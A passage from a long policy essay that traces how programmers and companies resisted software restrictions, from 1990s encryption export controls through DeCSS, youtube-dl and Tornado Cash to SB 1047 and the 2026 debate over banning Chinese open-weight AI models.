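On 14 January 2000 the government lifted most of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people export any encryption product to non-government users in all destinations. Companies still had to submit products for a one-time review, but someone who published open-source encryption on the web only had to notify the bureau, and no longer needed to print the code to export it.

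Zimmermann calls this a "triumph of activism". Hoffman goes further and writes that export controls on encryption ended when Green dropped off the FedEx box. He says that encryption left the Munitions List within months of the book, but it left in December 1996, before the book existed, and the controls continued for three more years.

Industry and its allies in Congress probably influenced the timing most. Several members had introduced bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but never had enough votes to override President Clinton's threatened veto. In 1999 one of these bills passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley, and that the administration avoided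 a new law that would have limited its choices. The armed forces also had reason to want change, because they were trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and the controls discouraged companies from making it secure.

The courts added some pressure. In 1999 an appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code online, and ruled that such code was protected speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another court reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, but only after the January rule. Diffie and Landau think the government was relieved to avoid a Supreme Court decision.

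The availability of foreign encryption products mattered a great deal in practice, even though President Clinton's 1996 order had barred exporters from citing it to argue for a licence. The order declared that exports could do harm even when foreigners sold comparable products. Companies lobbied against the controls because they were losing customers to foreign competitors. European governments, meanwhile, grew keener on strong encryption after learning of an American eavesdropping network called ECHELON. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would drop controls on exports to its members and close partners, and the United States followed with similar rules a month later.

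Defiance mattered mostly because it reduced what the controls could achieve. Diffie and Landau write that most researchers ignored the licensing rules for source code and that open-source software was too scattered to police. They give no figures, but PGP's spread supports their account. If foreigners could get strong encryption free, restricting American companies to selling them weak encryption lost the companies money and gained the government little intelligence. But PGP was available abroad for more than eight years before the controls fell, so programmers' disobedience was not enough to end them. Without the companies' complaints, the government might have kept a law that businesses obeyed even though hobbyists ignored it.

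Ian Grigg, who runs the blog Financial Cryptography, denies that the programmers won. He calls the relaxation of export controls "a tactical withdrawal" by a government that could no longer maintain them. In his view, the cypherpunks drifted apart once they had no clear enemy, encryption projects moved back to the United States, and officials found other ways to keep the internet insecure.

Grigg is right that the government kept some power. Its new rules still restricted sales to foreign governments and sales of products that protect large communication networks, which Diffie and Landau identify as the main targets of American eavesdropping. It also kept punishing earlier violations, announcing a $95,000 fine in February 2002 for unlicensed exports of encryption software in 1998 and 1999 (Bernstein, *Bernstein Declaration in Opposition*, 2002). Grigg's larger claim is weaker. He offers no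 evidence that officials caused the poor security he saw in 2008, and one of his readers blamed the difficulty of making encryption easy to use. Strong encryption has since become standard in web browsers, banking apps and messaging, so it is hard to call the outcome a strategic victory for the NSA.

An AI ban could end in a similar compromise. A government under pressure might stop pursuing hobbyists but keep strict rules for large companies. It would give up little protection by doing so if the danger comes mainly from the largest training runs.

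### Printing an AI model

PGP's supporters could print the program because source code is short, but the largest open-weight AI models now have trillions of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to its model card on Hugging Face. Each takes slightly more than four bits to store, and Hugging Face's file listing puts the whole package at 1.56 terabytes.

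To print weights, someone would have to turn them into characters. Base64, a common way of doing this, uses four characters for every three bytes. A page with 70 lines of 80 characters holds 5,600 characters, so Kimi K3 would need:

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 4/3 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 371 million pages

| What someone prints | Size | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| A short program that trains a small language model | 300 lines | 5 |
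| PGP 5.0 | 12 volumes | about 6,000 |
| Weights of gpt-oss-120B | 60 gigabytes | about 14 million |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | about 371 million |

Printed out, Kimi K3 would fill about 62,000 times as many pages as PGP 5.0. On ordinary office paper, printed on both sides, it would weigh more than 900 tonnes. Nijssen's scanner would need about 350 years to read it, and a thousand such scanners would need four months. Modern equipment is faster, and a page of densely printed dots could hold far more data than a page of letters. But even if each page held a hundred times as much, the model would take 3.7 million pages. A set of books the size of PGP 5.0 could hold only about 25 megabytes of weights in base64, enough for a model with some 50 million weights at four bits each, which is less than a fifty-thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

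Printing weights would also have much less legal value than printing source code. MIT Press could tell the State Department that people were able to read its book, but nobody could say that about 371 million pages of base64. A judge might well decide that the pages were legally no different from a disk.

The code for training a model fits in a pamphlet if it relies on a library such as PyTorch, and programmers could print it as easily as they printed PGP. Any ban on publishing training methods, such as Article 8 of the MIRI draft, would therefore face the old argument against restricting books, at least in the United States. But the printed code would be much less useful to its readers than PGP's was. Anyone who scanned and compiled PGP had a complete program that ran on a home computer, while training a large model also requires the data and thousands of chips.

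Developers who wanted to share weights lawfully would do better to copy C2Net and work in a country without the ban. Moonshot AI already publishes from China, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. An American law against publishing weights would not stop such releases, although an import ban like Hawley's would forbid Americans to download them. Sharing weights illegally has become easy, because 1.56 terabytes fits on a single cheap hard drive. Volunteers who once spent a weekend correcting scanned pages to stay within the law would have no comparable way to share a forbidden model. Unless they moved abroad, they would have to obey the ban, campaign against it or break it.

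## Republishing forbidden code in public, and what prosecution did to it

Since 1999 programmers have repeatedly answered bans and takedowns by publicly reposting the forbidden code, often under their own names. PGP's volunteers took great care to stay within the law, but many of the later reposters knew they might be breaking it.

People learn from a takedown that the code exists and that somebody powerful wants it gone. Some who had never heard of it then copy it out of curiosity, and others post it as a protest. The writer Mike Masnick named this the Streisand effect in 2005, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a little-known photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Posting a copy takes a few minutes, and the more people do it, the less likely any one of them is to be sued. Enforcers must then either bring many small cases, each of which draws more attention,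 or make an example of a few people. Those few tend to be the easiest to find, such as the program's author or the company that hosts it, and they may have had no part in the reposting.

### DeCSS

Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and an industry association licensed the keys to companies that made players. No licensed player ran on Linux. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, then 15, released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. This helped programmers who wanted to write a Linux player and also made films easier to copy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 had just made it illegal in the United States to offer the public a tool designed mainly to break the protection on copyrighted works.

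In December 1999 the association sued Andrew Bunner, who had reposted the program, and several hundred mostly unidentified people in California for revealing a trade secret. Its lawyers then filed the code in the public court record by mistake and had to ask the judge to seal it. A month later eight studios sued three people in New York under the DMCA. Two settled, and the third was Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS off the magazine's website, and Corley complied but kept links to other sites that had it. The magazine urged readers to post more copies, which it called "electronic civil disobedience", and by the trial that July it listed several hundred sites.

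David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for Corley. He also ran an online gallery, under his own name, to show that no sensible line separates a program from a description of it. The gallery presented the descrambling method as working code, plain English, a song, a T-shirt and hundreds of haiku stanzas by Seth Schoen. One contributor shortened the method to 434 characters. Touretzky asked which of these a court could forbid if it forbade the program.

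Judge Kaplan ruled against Corley in August 2000, and an appeals court did the same in November 2001. Both agreed that code is speech but held that Congress could regulate what the code does when a computer runs it. Kaplan admitted that an injunction might achieve little with so many copies in circulation, but he issued one because he did not want to reward people for spreading a program as fast as they could.

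In California, by contrast, an appeals court ruled in February 2004 that the preliminary injunction against Bunner had been a mistake, because DeCSS had probably spread so widely by then that the encryption method was no longer secret. Mass reposting can thus defeat a law that protects secrets, but it is much less useful against a law that forbids a tool because of what it does, as an AI ban presumably would.

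Johansen ran the greatest risk, since the Americans faced only civil suits. Norwegian police searched his home in January 2000, and prosecutors accused him of breaking into protected data. Courts acquitted him in January 2003 and again that December, ruling that he was entitled to watch films he had bought. Norway had no equivalent of the DMCA's ban on circumvention tools until 2005. The American ban is still in force.

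### The AACS key on Digg

Films on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs used a newer encryption system, AACS. In February 2007 a member of an internet forum worked out a key, a single 16-byte number, that unlocked nearly every disc then on sale. In April the consortium behind AACS began sending websites letters that demanded the key's removal under the DMCA. One recipient was Digg, a site where users voted news stories onto the front page.

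On 1 May Digg deleted stories that contained the number and closed some users' accounts. Users responded by submitting the number repeatedly until it filled the front page. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, posted the number himself and promised to stop deleting it, even if a lawsuit closed the site. A Google search for the number found fewer than 10,000 pages on the afternoon of 1 May and nearly 300,000 the next morning. People sang it, printed it on T-shirts and encoded it as stripes of colour. The consortium announced legal and technical steps, but apparently sued neither Digg nor its users.

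Digg's users had unusual leverage, because the site had nothing to show without their submissions. They were also resisting only a letter from a private consortium. A company under criminal indictment would find it much harder to side with its users.

The consortium stopped using the key, so films released from late May needed a new one. Hackers found the replacement almost at once. The old key remained on hundreds of thousands of web pages, but it was useless for new films. Nobody can revoke an AI model's published weights in this way.

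### youtube-dl

Reposters did better when the law was probably on their side. youtube-dl is a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and many other sites. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America told GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, that the program got around YouTube's copy protection and so violated the DMCA. The association cited as evidence the program's automated tests, which referred to music videos by Taylor Swift and others.

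GitHub removed youtube-dl and 17 copies of it. Programmers posted many more copies, and one programmer made the code appear inside GitHub's own public archive of takedown notices. GitHub warned that people who kept reposting the code could lose their accounts. But its chief executive, Nat Friedman, contacted the maintainers and offered to help restore the project, and they removed the disputed tests. The EFF wrote to GitHub that the program obtained videos the same way a browser does, by running code that YouTube sends to every visitor, and so broke no protection. On 16 November, 24 days after the complaint, GitHub restored the project. It also set up a $1 million fund for developers' legal defence and promised that lawyers and engineers would examine such complaints before it acted on them.

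The reposts kept the program available for those weeks and embarrassed GitHub. The EFF's argument and the maintainers' edit probably mattered more, because they gave GitHub a legal reason to reverse its decision. Record companies later pursued an easier target, the small German firm that hosted youtube-dl's website, and in 2023 a Hamburg court ordered it to take the site down.

Copies alone would not have kept the program working for long, because video sites change constantly and a downloader soon breaks unless somebody repairs it. Its users also needed maintainers, who have to work on it for years and are easy to identify.

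### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

The developers of Tornado Cash suffered far more for their software than any of these reposters did. It hid the origin of payments on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network on which anyone can normally follow money from one account to the next. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) explain how it worked in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. A user paid a fixed sum, such as one ether (the network's currency), into a shared pool, along with a code calculated from a secret number. Later the user proved mathematically that they knew the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the software paid the money to a new account. Because all deposits in a pool were the same size, an observer could not match deposits with withdrawals if enough people used the pool. The software was a set of smart contracts, programs stored on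 the network itself, which nobody, including the developers, could alter or delete.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury accused it of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers, according to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* (Lang, 2025). Some people also used it lawfully, for privacy. The EFF, which opposed the sanctions, said about a third of Tornado Cash's use was allegedly illegal.

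The order didn't make clear whether "Tornado Cash" meant an open-source project, the smart contracts, a website or a group of people, as the EFF pointed out at the time. As a precaution, GitHub removed the source code and the main developers' accounts. Within days Dutch authorities arrested one of those developers, Alexey Pertsev.

Matthew Green, who teaches cryptography at Johns Hopkins University, had used the code in his classes. He posted a copy on GitHub under his own name, and the EFF represented him. The EFF argued that the First Amendment protected the copy and that removing it would do nothing to stop money laundering, because the working program would stay on Ethereum whether or not students could read its source code. Green maintained that he was obeying the law, so he was not practising civil disobedience in Rawls's sense.

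Five weeks after the order, the Treasury issued guidance that supported Green. Americans could copy the source code, post it online, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts". GitHub soon restored the original code in read-only form. The EFF had written to the Treasury about Green but got no substantive answer, so it is unclear whether his repost prompted the guidance. The guidance was also narrow, and the EFF (2023) complained that it left unclear whether developers could improve the code or reuse part of it in another project, and that nobody knew what the "additional facts" might be.

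By then most of the users had gone. Cristodaro and colleagues counted Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum and two other networks, and found that both fell by more than 90% on every network within a month of the sanctions. Weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from an average of over 3,800 and settled in the low hundreds. The pools for the largest sums emptied first. Each departure made the remaining users easier to identify, which gave them a reason to leave too. The study excluded clones of Tornado Cash, so some people may have switched to those. Still, use fell so abruptly on all three networks that the sanctions almost certainly caused most of the decline. The abstract mentions a partial recovery after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, but the weekly counts show none.

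An AI model would be less vulnerable to this kind of collapse. A mixer such as Tornado Cash needs many users to work well, whereas someone who has a model's weights can run them alone and get the full benefit.

A lawsuit against the Treasury by six users, funded by Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, ended the sanctions. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled for the users because the law let the Treasury block only property, and smart contracts that nobody can own or control are not property. The lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, but the appeals judges replied that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), a law firm's account of the case. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, and government lawyers told the lower court in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that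 the dispute was moot. The new Trump administration was friendly to the cryptocurrency industry, which probably made the Treasury more willing to give up.

The court based its ruling on the meaning of "property" rather than on free speech, so the ruling offers little protection to people who publish other forbidden code. Congress could easily write an AI ban that applied regardless of who owned the weights.

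### The prosecution of Pertsev and Storm

The criminal cases continued after the sanctions ended. Dutch prosecutors charged Pertsev, and American prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, the other two founders of Tornado Cash. Prosecutors apparently charged nobody just for reposting the code, and Green kept teaching.

In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges found that criminals had laundered more than $2 billion through Tornado Cash, according to the Dutch judiciary's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. Pertsev said he had wanted to give people privacy and had no technical means of stopping criminals. The judges replied that he and the other founders had designed the software that way, and that he should have built in safeguards if he wanted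 to be able to act against abuse. They also held against him that he had discussed the thefts in chat groups and kept improving the software until his arrest. The court confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

This reasoning should worry anyone who publishes powerful AI models. A developer who releases weights also gives up the ability to stop misuse, and in Pertsev's case the court treated that choice as part of his guilt. But the court also found that Tornado Cash was not a legitimate tool that criminals abused, because it combined maximum anonymity with almost no controls. A court would struggle to describe a general-purpose language model that way.

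Pertsev left custody in early 2025 to work on his appeal. By Dutch Blockchain Week in 2026, the appeal court had not set a hearing date, and the moderator of a panel there hoped for a hearing in 2027. DeFi Education Fund, an American advocacy group that supports both defendants, reported on the panel in *Can Code Commit a Crime?*

Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors presented him as a businessman rather than a programmer with opinions. They argued that he and his partners had paid for the infrastructure, advertised the service and made more than $12 million from it while knowing that criminals were using it, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. His lawyers answered that users always kept control of their own money, and that he could not control the software once it was running.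 On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, which each carry up to 20 years.

Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction. He argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it, as DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) reports. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, had told an industry audience that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. In March 2026 prosecutors nevertheless asked to try Storm again on the two unresolved charges. Failla first planned the retrial for late 2026. In August she moved it to 26 April 2027, with the motion for acquittal still undecided, according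 to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

Three years after his arrest, Storm still did not know whether his conviction would stand. Semenov stayed on the sanctions list after the Treasury removed the software, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The American authorities have not arrested him. The government had in effect stopped trying to ban the program but continued to pursue the people who made it.

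### Whether other developers stopped

Many people have said that these cases frightened developers, but few have tried to measure it. The EFF described a "wave of fear and uncertainty" in the open-source community after GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code. In its account of a court brief against the sanctions, it said the project had seen little or no further development. The EFF gave no figures and was arguing a case. When the Dutch court convicted Pertsev, Axios' *Tornado Cash developer convicted in The Netherlands* (2024) predicted that other programmers would become reluctant to work on privacy software. At Dutch Blockchain Week, André Omietanski, the chief lawyer of the privacy software company Aztec Labs, warned that founders would set up their companies outside the European Union. He may be right, but his company would benefit from a more lenient law.

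Developers' actions are better evidence. In April 2024 American prosecutors charged the two founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixer, who pleaded guilty the following year. Within days of the charges, the French company ACINQ announced that it would withdraw its bitcoin wallet, Phoenix, from American app stores because it could no longer tell whether the law treated such products as money transmitters. Phoenix returned about a year later, after the Justice Department had softened its policy. The DMCA had a similar effect in 2001. Shortly after the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious flaw in a system for protecting digital video, but he refused to publish the details because he often travelled to the United States and feared prosecution there.

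ACINQ and Ferguson had lawful work to protect, and neither was a target. Both withdrew without waiting for a court to decide whether the law covered them. People in that position probably outnumber those who would post forbidden code on principle, but they are much less visible because outsiders don't see the programs they decide not to publish.

Milder sanctions had less effect. In 2019 GitHub restricted its services for users in certain countries, including Iran, and two years later it lifted the restrictions for some of them. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) examined about 156,000 user profiles and found that many of the affected developers managed to keep working, and that they came back to GitHub once they regained full access. But these developers had lost some conveniences because of where they lived, and nobody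 was threatening to imprison them for what they wrote. Developers seem able to put up with a good deal of obstruction, but they seem much more cautious when a prosecutor has shown that he will charge individuals.

Storm's prosecution also gave the industry a reason to campaign. In February 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from criminal prosecution over their code, according to the Crypto Valley Journal.

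### What reposting changed

| Case | Size of the code | Who bore the risk | Did the code stay available? | Did the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCSS | As little as 434 characters | Johansen, whom courts acquitted; Corley and Bunner, whom companies sued | Yes | No, although Bunner won on trade secrets |
| AACS key | 16 bytes | Digg | Yes, but it did not work on newer discs | No |
| youtube-dl | A few megabytes | The maintainers and their hosting companies | Yes, despite 24 days off GitHub | No, although GitHub changed its own procedure |
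| Tornado Cash | A few hundred lines of smart contracts, plus a website | Pertsev, Storm and Semenov | Yes, but use fell by more than 90% | Yes, after users sued |

Reposting kept all four pieces of code available and made them famous, but it did not get any rule repealed. Only the sanctions order was defeated, by plaintiffs with the backing of a rich company. The reposts also did not make the original developers safer. Prosecutors can examine the years of messages, decisions and payments a maintainer leaves, whereas someone who posts a copy can delete it and have nothing more to do with the project.

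Model weights are too large to paste into comments the way Digg's users pasted the AACS key, but a determined group can still copy them. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, somebody leaked the weights. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies kept circulating and developers openly built on them. In July Meta released a successor that almost anyone could download.

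Meta was protecting its own terms of use and could change its mind when that suited it, but a government that had declared such models dangerous would find that harder. It would more likely do what prosecutors did with Tornado Cash, charging a few of the people who trained, improved or promoted the models and leaving alone most people who had a copy. Existing weights would then remain available, but fewer people would work openly on new ones.

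## Campaigns to stop a law before it passes: SB 1047 and the 2026 fight over open-weight models

Open-source developers have so far campaigned against AI restrictions much more than they have defied them. In 2024 they helped defeat California's Senate Bill 1047, and in July 2026 they opposed a reported American plan to ban Chinese open-weight models. Investors and technology companies did much of the organising both times, and no prominent opponent seems to have threatened to break the law.

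### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard the model against theft, write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and test before release whether it could cause or enable "critical harm". The term covered disasters such as a biological attack with mass casualties, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

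The bill would not have banned any existing open model. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that no publicly released model had reached 10²⁶ operations and that nobody would need a licence to train or release a model. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 1047 began to require tests. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both exceed MIRI's limit, but their training used only about 1/25 and 1/20 of the operations needed to reach SB 1047's threshold. Opponents of SB 1047 were therefore fighting safety duties for a few rich companies, and a real ban would probably provoke stronger opposition from them.

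### What open-source developers feared

They worried mainly that a company that published weights would be held responsible for what strangers did with them. On 8 August 2024 the browser maker Mozilla wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. Their letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in *Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face Provide Comments on California's SB 1047*, compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

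The comparison is imperfect, because the bill dealt with catastrophes and didn't require developers to prevent every crime. But the three organisations had a stronger point about modified copies. The developer of a large model had to consider the harm that other people's versions might do, including those with the safeguards removed, even though no company can test every version that others might make from its model.

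Wiener answered that SB 1047 added little to developers' existing legal risk. In most states, anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary liability law. He wrote that under his bill only California's Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. He seems to have overstated this limit, since legislators later removed a power to sue over negligent safety practices even when no catastrophe had occurred.

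The shutdown duty also alarmed people because, if it covered every copy of a model, nobody who had published weights could comply. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that this duty and the safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener replied that he had never meant it to cover copies outside the developer's control, and by the start of July he had amended the bill to say so.

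A third fear was that the bill would hurt developers it did not cover. Almost no volunteer or start-up could spend $100 million on training, but many built on weights that companies such as Meta gave away. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, told California's governor that the bill would make it "far too risky" for big organisations to release weights and so would kill the open-source community that depended on them. High thresholds do not address this fear, because the companies above them were the ones publishing the largest open models. The prediction was plausible, but nobody could test it, because the harm would have been releases that never happened.

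Mozilla and its partners also disliked the bill's vagueness. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, a phrase the bill defined mainly as not meaning certainty. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change which models the bill covered, and the three organisations feared that it would let the rules extend to start-ups and universities as computing became cheaper. However, they praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and asked for changes rather than simply demanding that Wiener drop the bill.

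### Whether developers could have gone to jail

In June 2024 Y Combinator and more than a hundred start-up founders wrote to California's legislators that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said more cautiously that SB 1047 would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability".

Both were referring to a real provision. At that stage the bill required developers to certify their compliance to the state under penalty of perjury, which in California can bring up to four years in prison. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement. As Wiener wrote in his reply, neither an honest mistake about how a model would behave nor harm the model caused was perjury.

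Y Combinator's claim was therefore false. A developer whose model did unexpected damage would have committed no crime under the bill, although one who certified tests that never took place might have. Careful lawyers could still have worried about cases in between, because a certificate about future risk is partly a prediction, and a prosecutor might have used an engineer's private doubts as evidence that the company didn't believe what it signed. Even then, the prosecutor would have had to prove a deliberate lie. a16z's wording was literally accurate but left out this requirement.

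### Amendments, votes and polls

On 15 August legislators amended the bill heavily, partly at the suggestion of the AI company Anthropic. They removed the penalty of perjury and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care", and the Frontier Model Division with a smaller board. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity, but could no longer seek damages for negligence before any harm had occurred.

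They also protected people who fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on new data. Someone who fine-tuned a large model would take on a developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million on it, and hobbyists spend a tiny fraction of that. But the original developer remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned for less, so the amendment didn't settle the fear that companies would withhold the weights volunteers relied on.

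Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mozilla still opposed it. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. At the end of August the Assembly approved the amended bill by about three to one, and the Senate accepted the changes by a similar margin.

Each side had a poll that showed the public agreed with it. In July the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked Californian voters about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models did catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Of those voters, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed SB 1047, told the voters it polled that the bill would set up a new agency to decide how people could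 develop AI. It also told them that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. Of these voters, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the institute's, because the bill would have placed no duties on a start-up that had not spent many millions on a model. But the institute's question mentioned no drawbacks. The 31-point gap in support suggests that most respondents knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them, so neither result is good evidence of a settled opinion.

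### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was being used for risky purposes.

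The campaigners got the result they wanted, but his message did not mention open source. A legislature that took his reasoning literally might write a law that covered smaller models too, which would affect far more open-source developers than SB 1047 would have.

### Grassroots or investors

Wiener accused Y Combinator and a16z of spreading inaccurate claims through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. Both firms make money when start-ups do well, and start-ups save a lot of money by building on free models. The bill had organized supporters too, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that warns AI could cause human extinction.

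The names on an open letter give some idea of who opposed the bill. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which anyone could sign online, gathered 228 signatures. Judging by the job titles people gave, about 90 had founded or ran companies, and roughly a dozen more were investors. Three worked for a16z. Many signers were academics, and Berkeley professors headed the list. Only a handful gave an open-source group as their affiliation, including the president of a French Linux club.

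The opposition came mostly from people who build businesses on open models. But two non-profits, Mozilla and EleutherAI, made their own case, more carefully than Y Combinator did, and several researchers wrote to the governor that their work on AI safety or education depended on open weights. So investors did not invent the objections. They added organisation, publicity and the false claim about jail. A developer who believed that claim would have had a much stronger reason to oppose the bill than its text gave, so the intensity of the opposition is a poor guide to how people would react to a law they had read.

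Signatories threatened to leave the state. "Don't make us leave California!" wrote the head of one start-up. Jeffrey Quesnelle, who founded the open-model company Nous Research, told the governor that it had already begun to move its offices out of California. He drew on the history of PGP to justify leaving rather than defying the law, comparing SB 1047 to the encryption controls of the 1990s and adding that moving to another state is much easier than moving to another country.

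Wiener thought the threat to leave California was empty, since the bill applied to anyone who did business there, wherever their offices were. A company would have had to give up its Californian customers to escape the bill. A volunteer group that only gave weights away might have argued that it did no business in California, but few such groups could have afforded to train a model large enough for the bill to cover.

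In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require a shutdown capability or make developers liable for catastrophes.

### Eighteen days without Claude

In 2026 the federal government gave companies a practical reason to want models that nobody could switch off. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone worldwide. It restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), which five Democratic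 senators sent to the administration in August, recounts what followed the order.

The department cited a security concern but did not say what it was. Later accounts described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The senators wanted public standards and a chance for companies to appeal, but did not object to restrictions in general. They warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the order of 12 June.

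Someone with a copy of an open-weight model would have noticed nothing on 12 June. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that the episode made it reasonable for companies to worry about what the government might do to open models.

### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune's (2026) article on the open letter that followed ranked the model among the most capable in the world. *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a leading programming leaderboard. Americans could now get a model close to the best closed models from a Chinese company that was about to give it away.

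About four days later, reports appeared that the Trump administration had revived the idea of banning Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), which cites Axios.

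On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable 5, as Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reported. Distilling a model means training another one on its answers, which costs much less than training one from scratch. The accusation gave officials a second argument for a ban, that K3 was in effect stolen property.

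Moonshot did not publish K3's full weights until 27 July, according to Huxiu, so for eleven days Washington was debating a model that nobody outside the company could download. A ban in that period could have stopped American platforms from ever hosting the weights. After the release, regulators enforcing a ban would have had to deal with copies already downloaded in the United States.

### The letters of July 2026

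Small companies protested first. On 22 July a new group, the Little Tech Association, sent letters from nearly 200 start-ups to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand their market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

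Huxiu, which counted 179 signatories, reported that nearly half the start-ups the association surveyed had built their products directly on Chinese open-weight models. The association had an incentive to stress this dependence, and start-ups that used Chinese models were presumably the most likely to answer. Many of them could also have switched to another model with some difficulty. But they would still have lost something they used every day, unlike nearly all the start-ups that fought SB 1047.

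Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from much larger companies, followed two days later. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM. Tom's Hardware noted that none of them sold access to a leading closed model. Google and OpenAI, which do, joined over the weekend. The total reached 133 by 28 July and 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 organisations signed.

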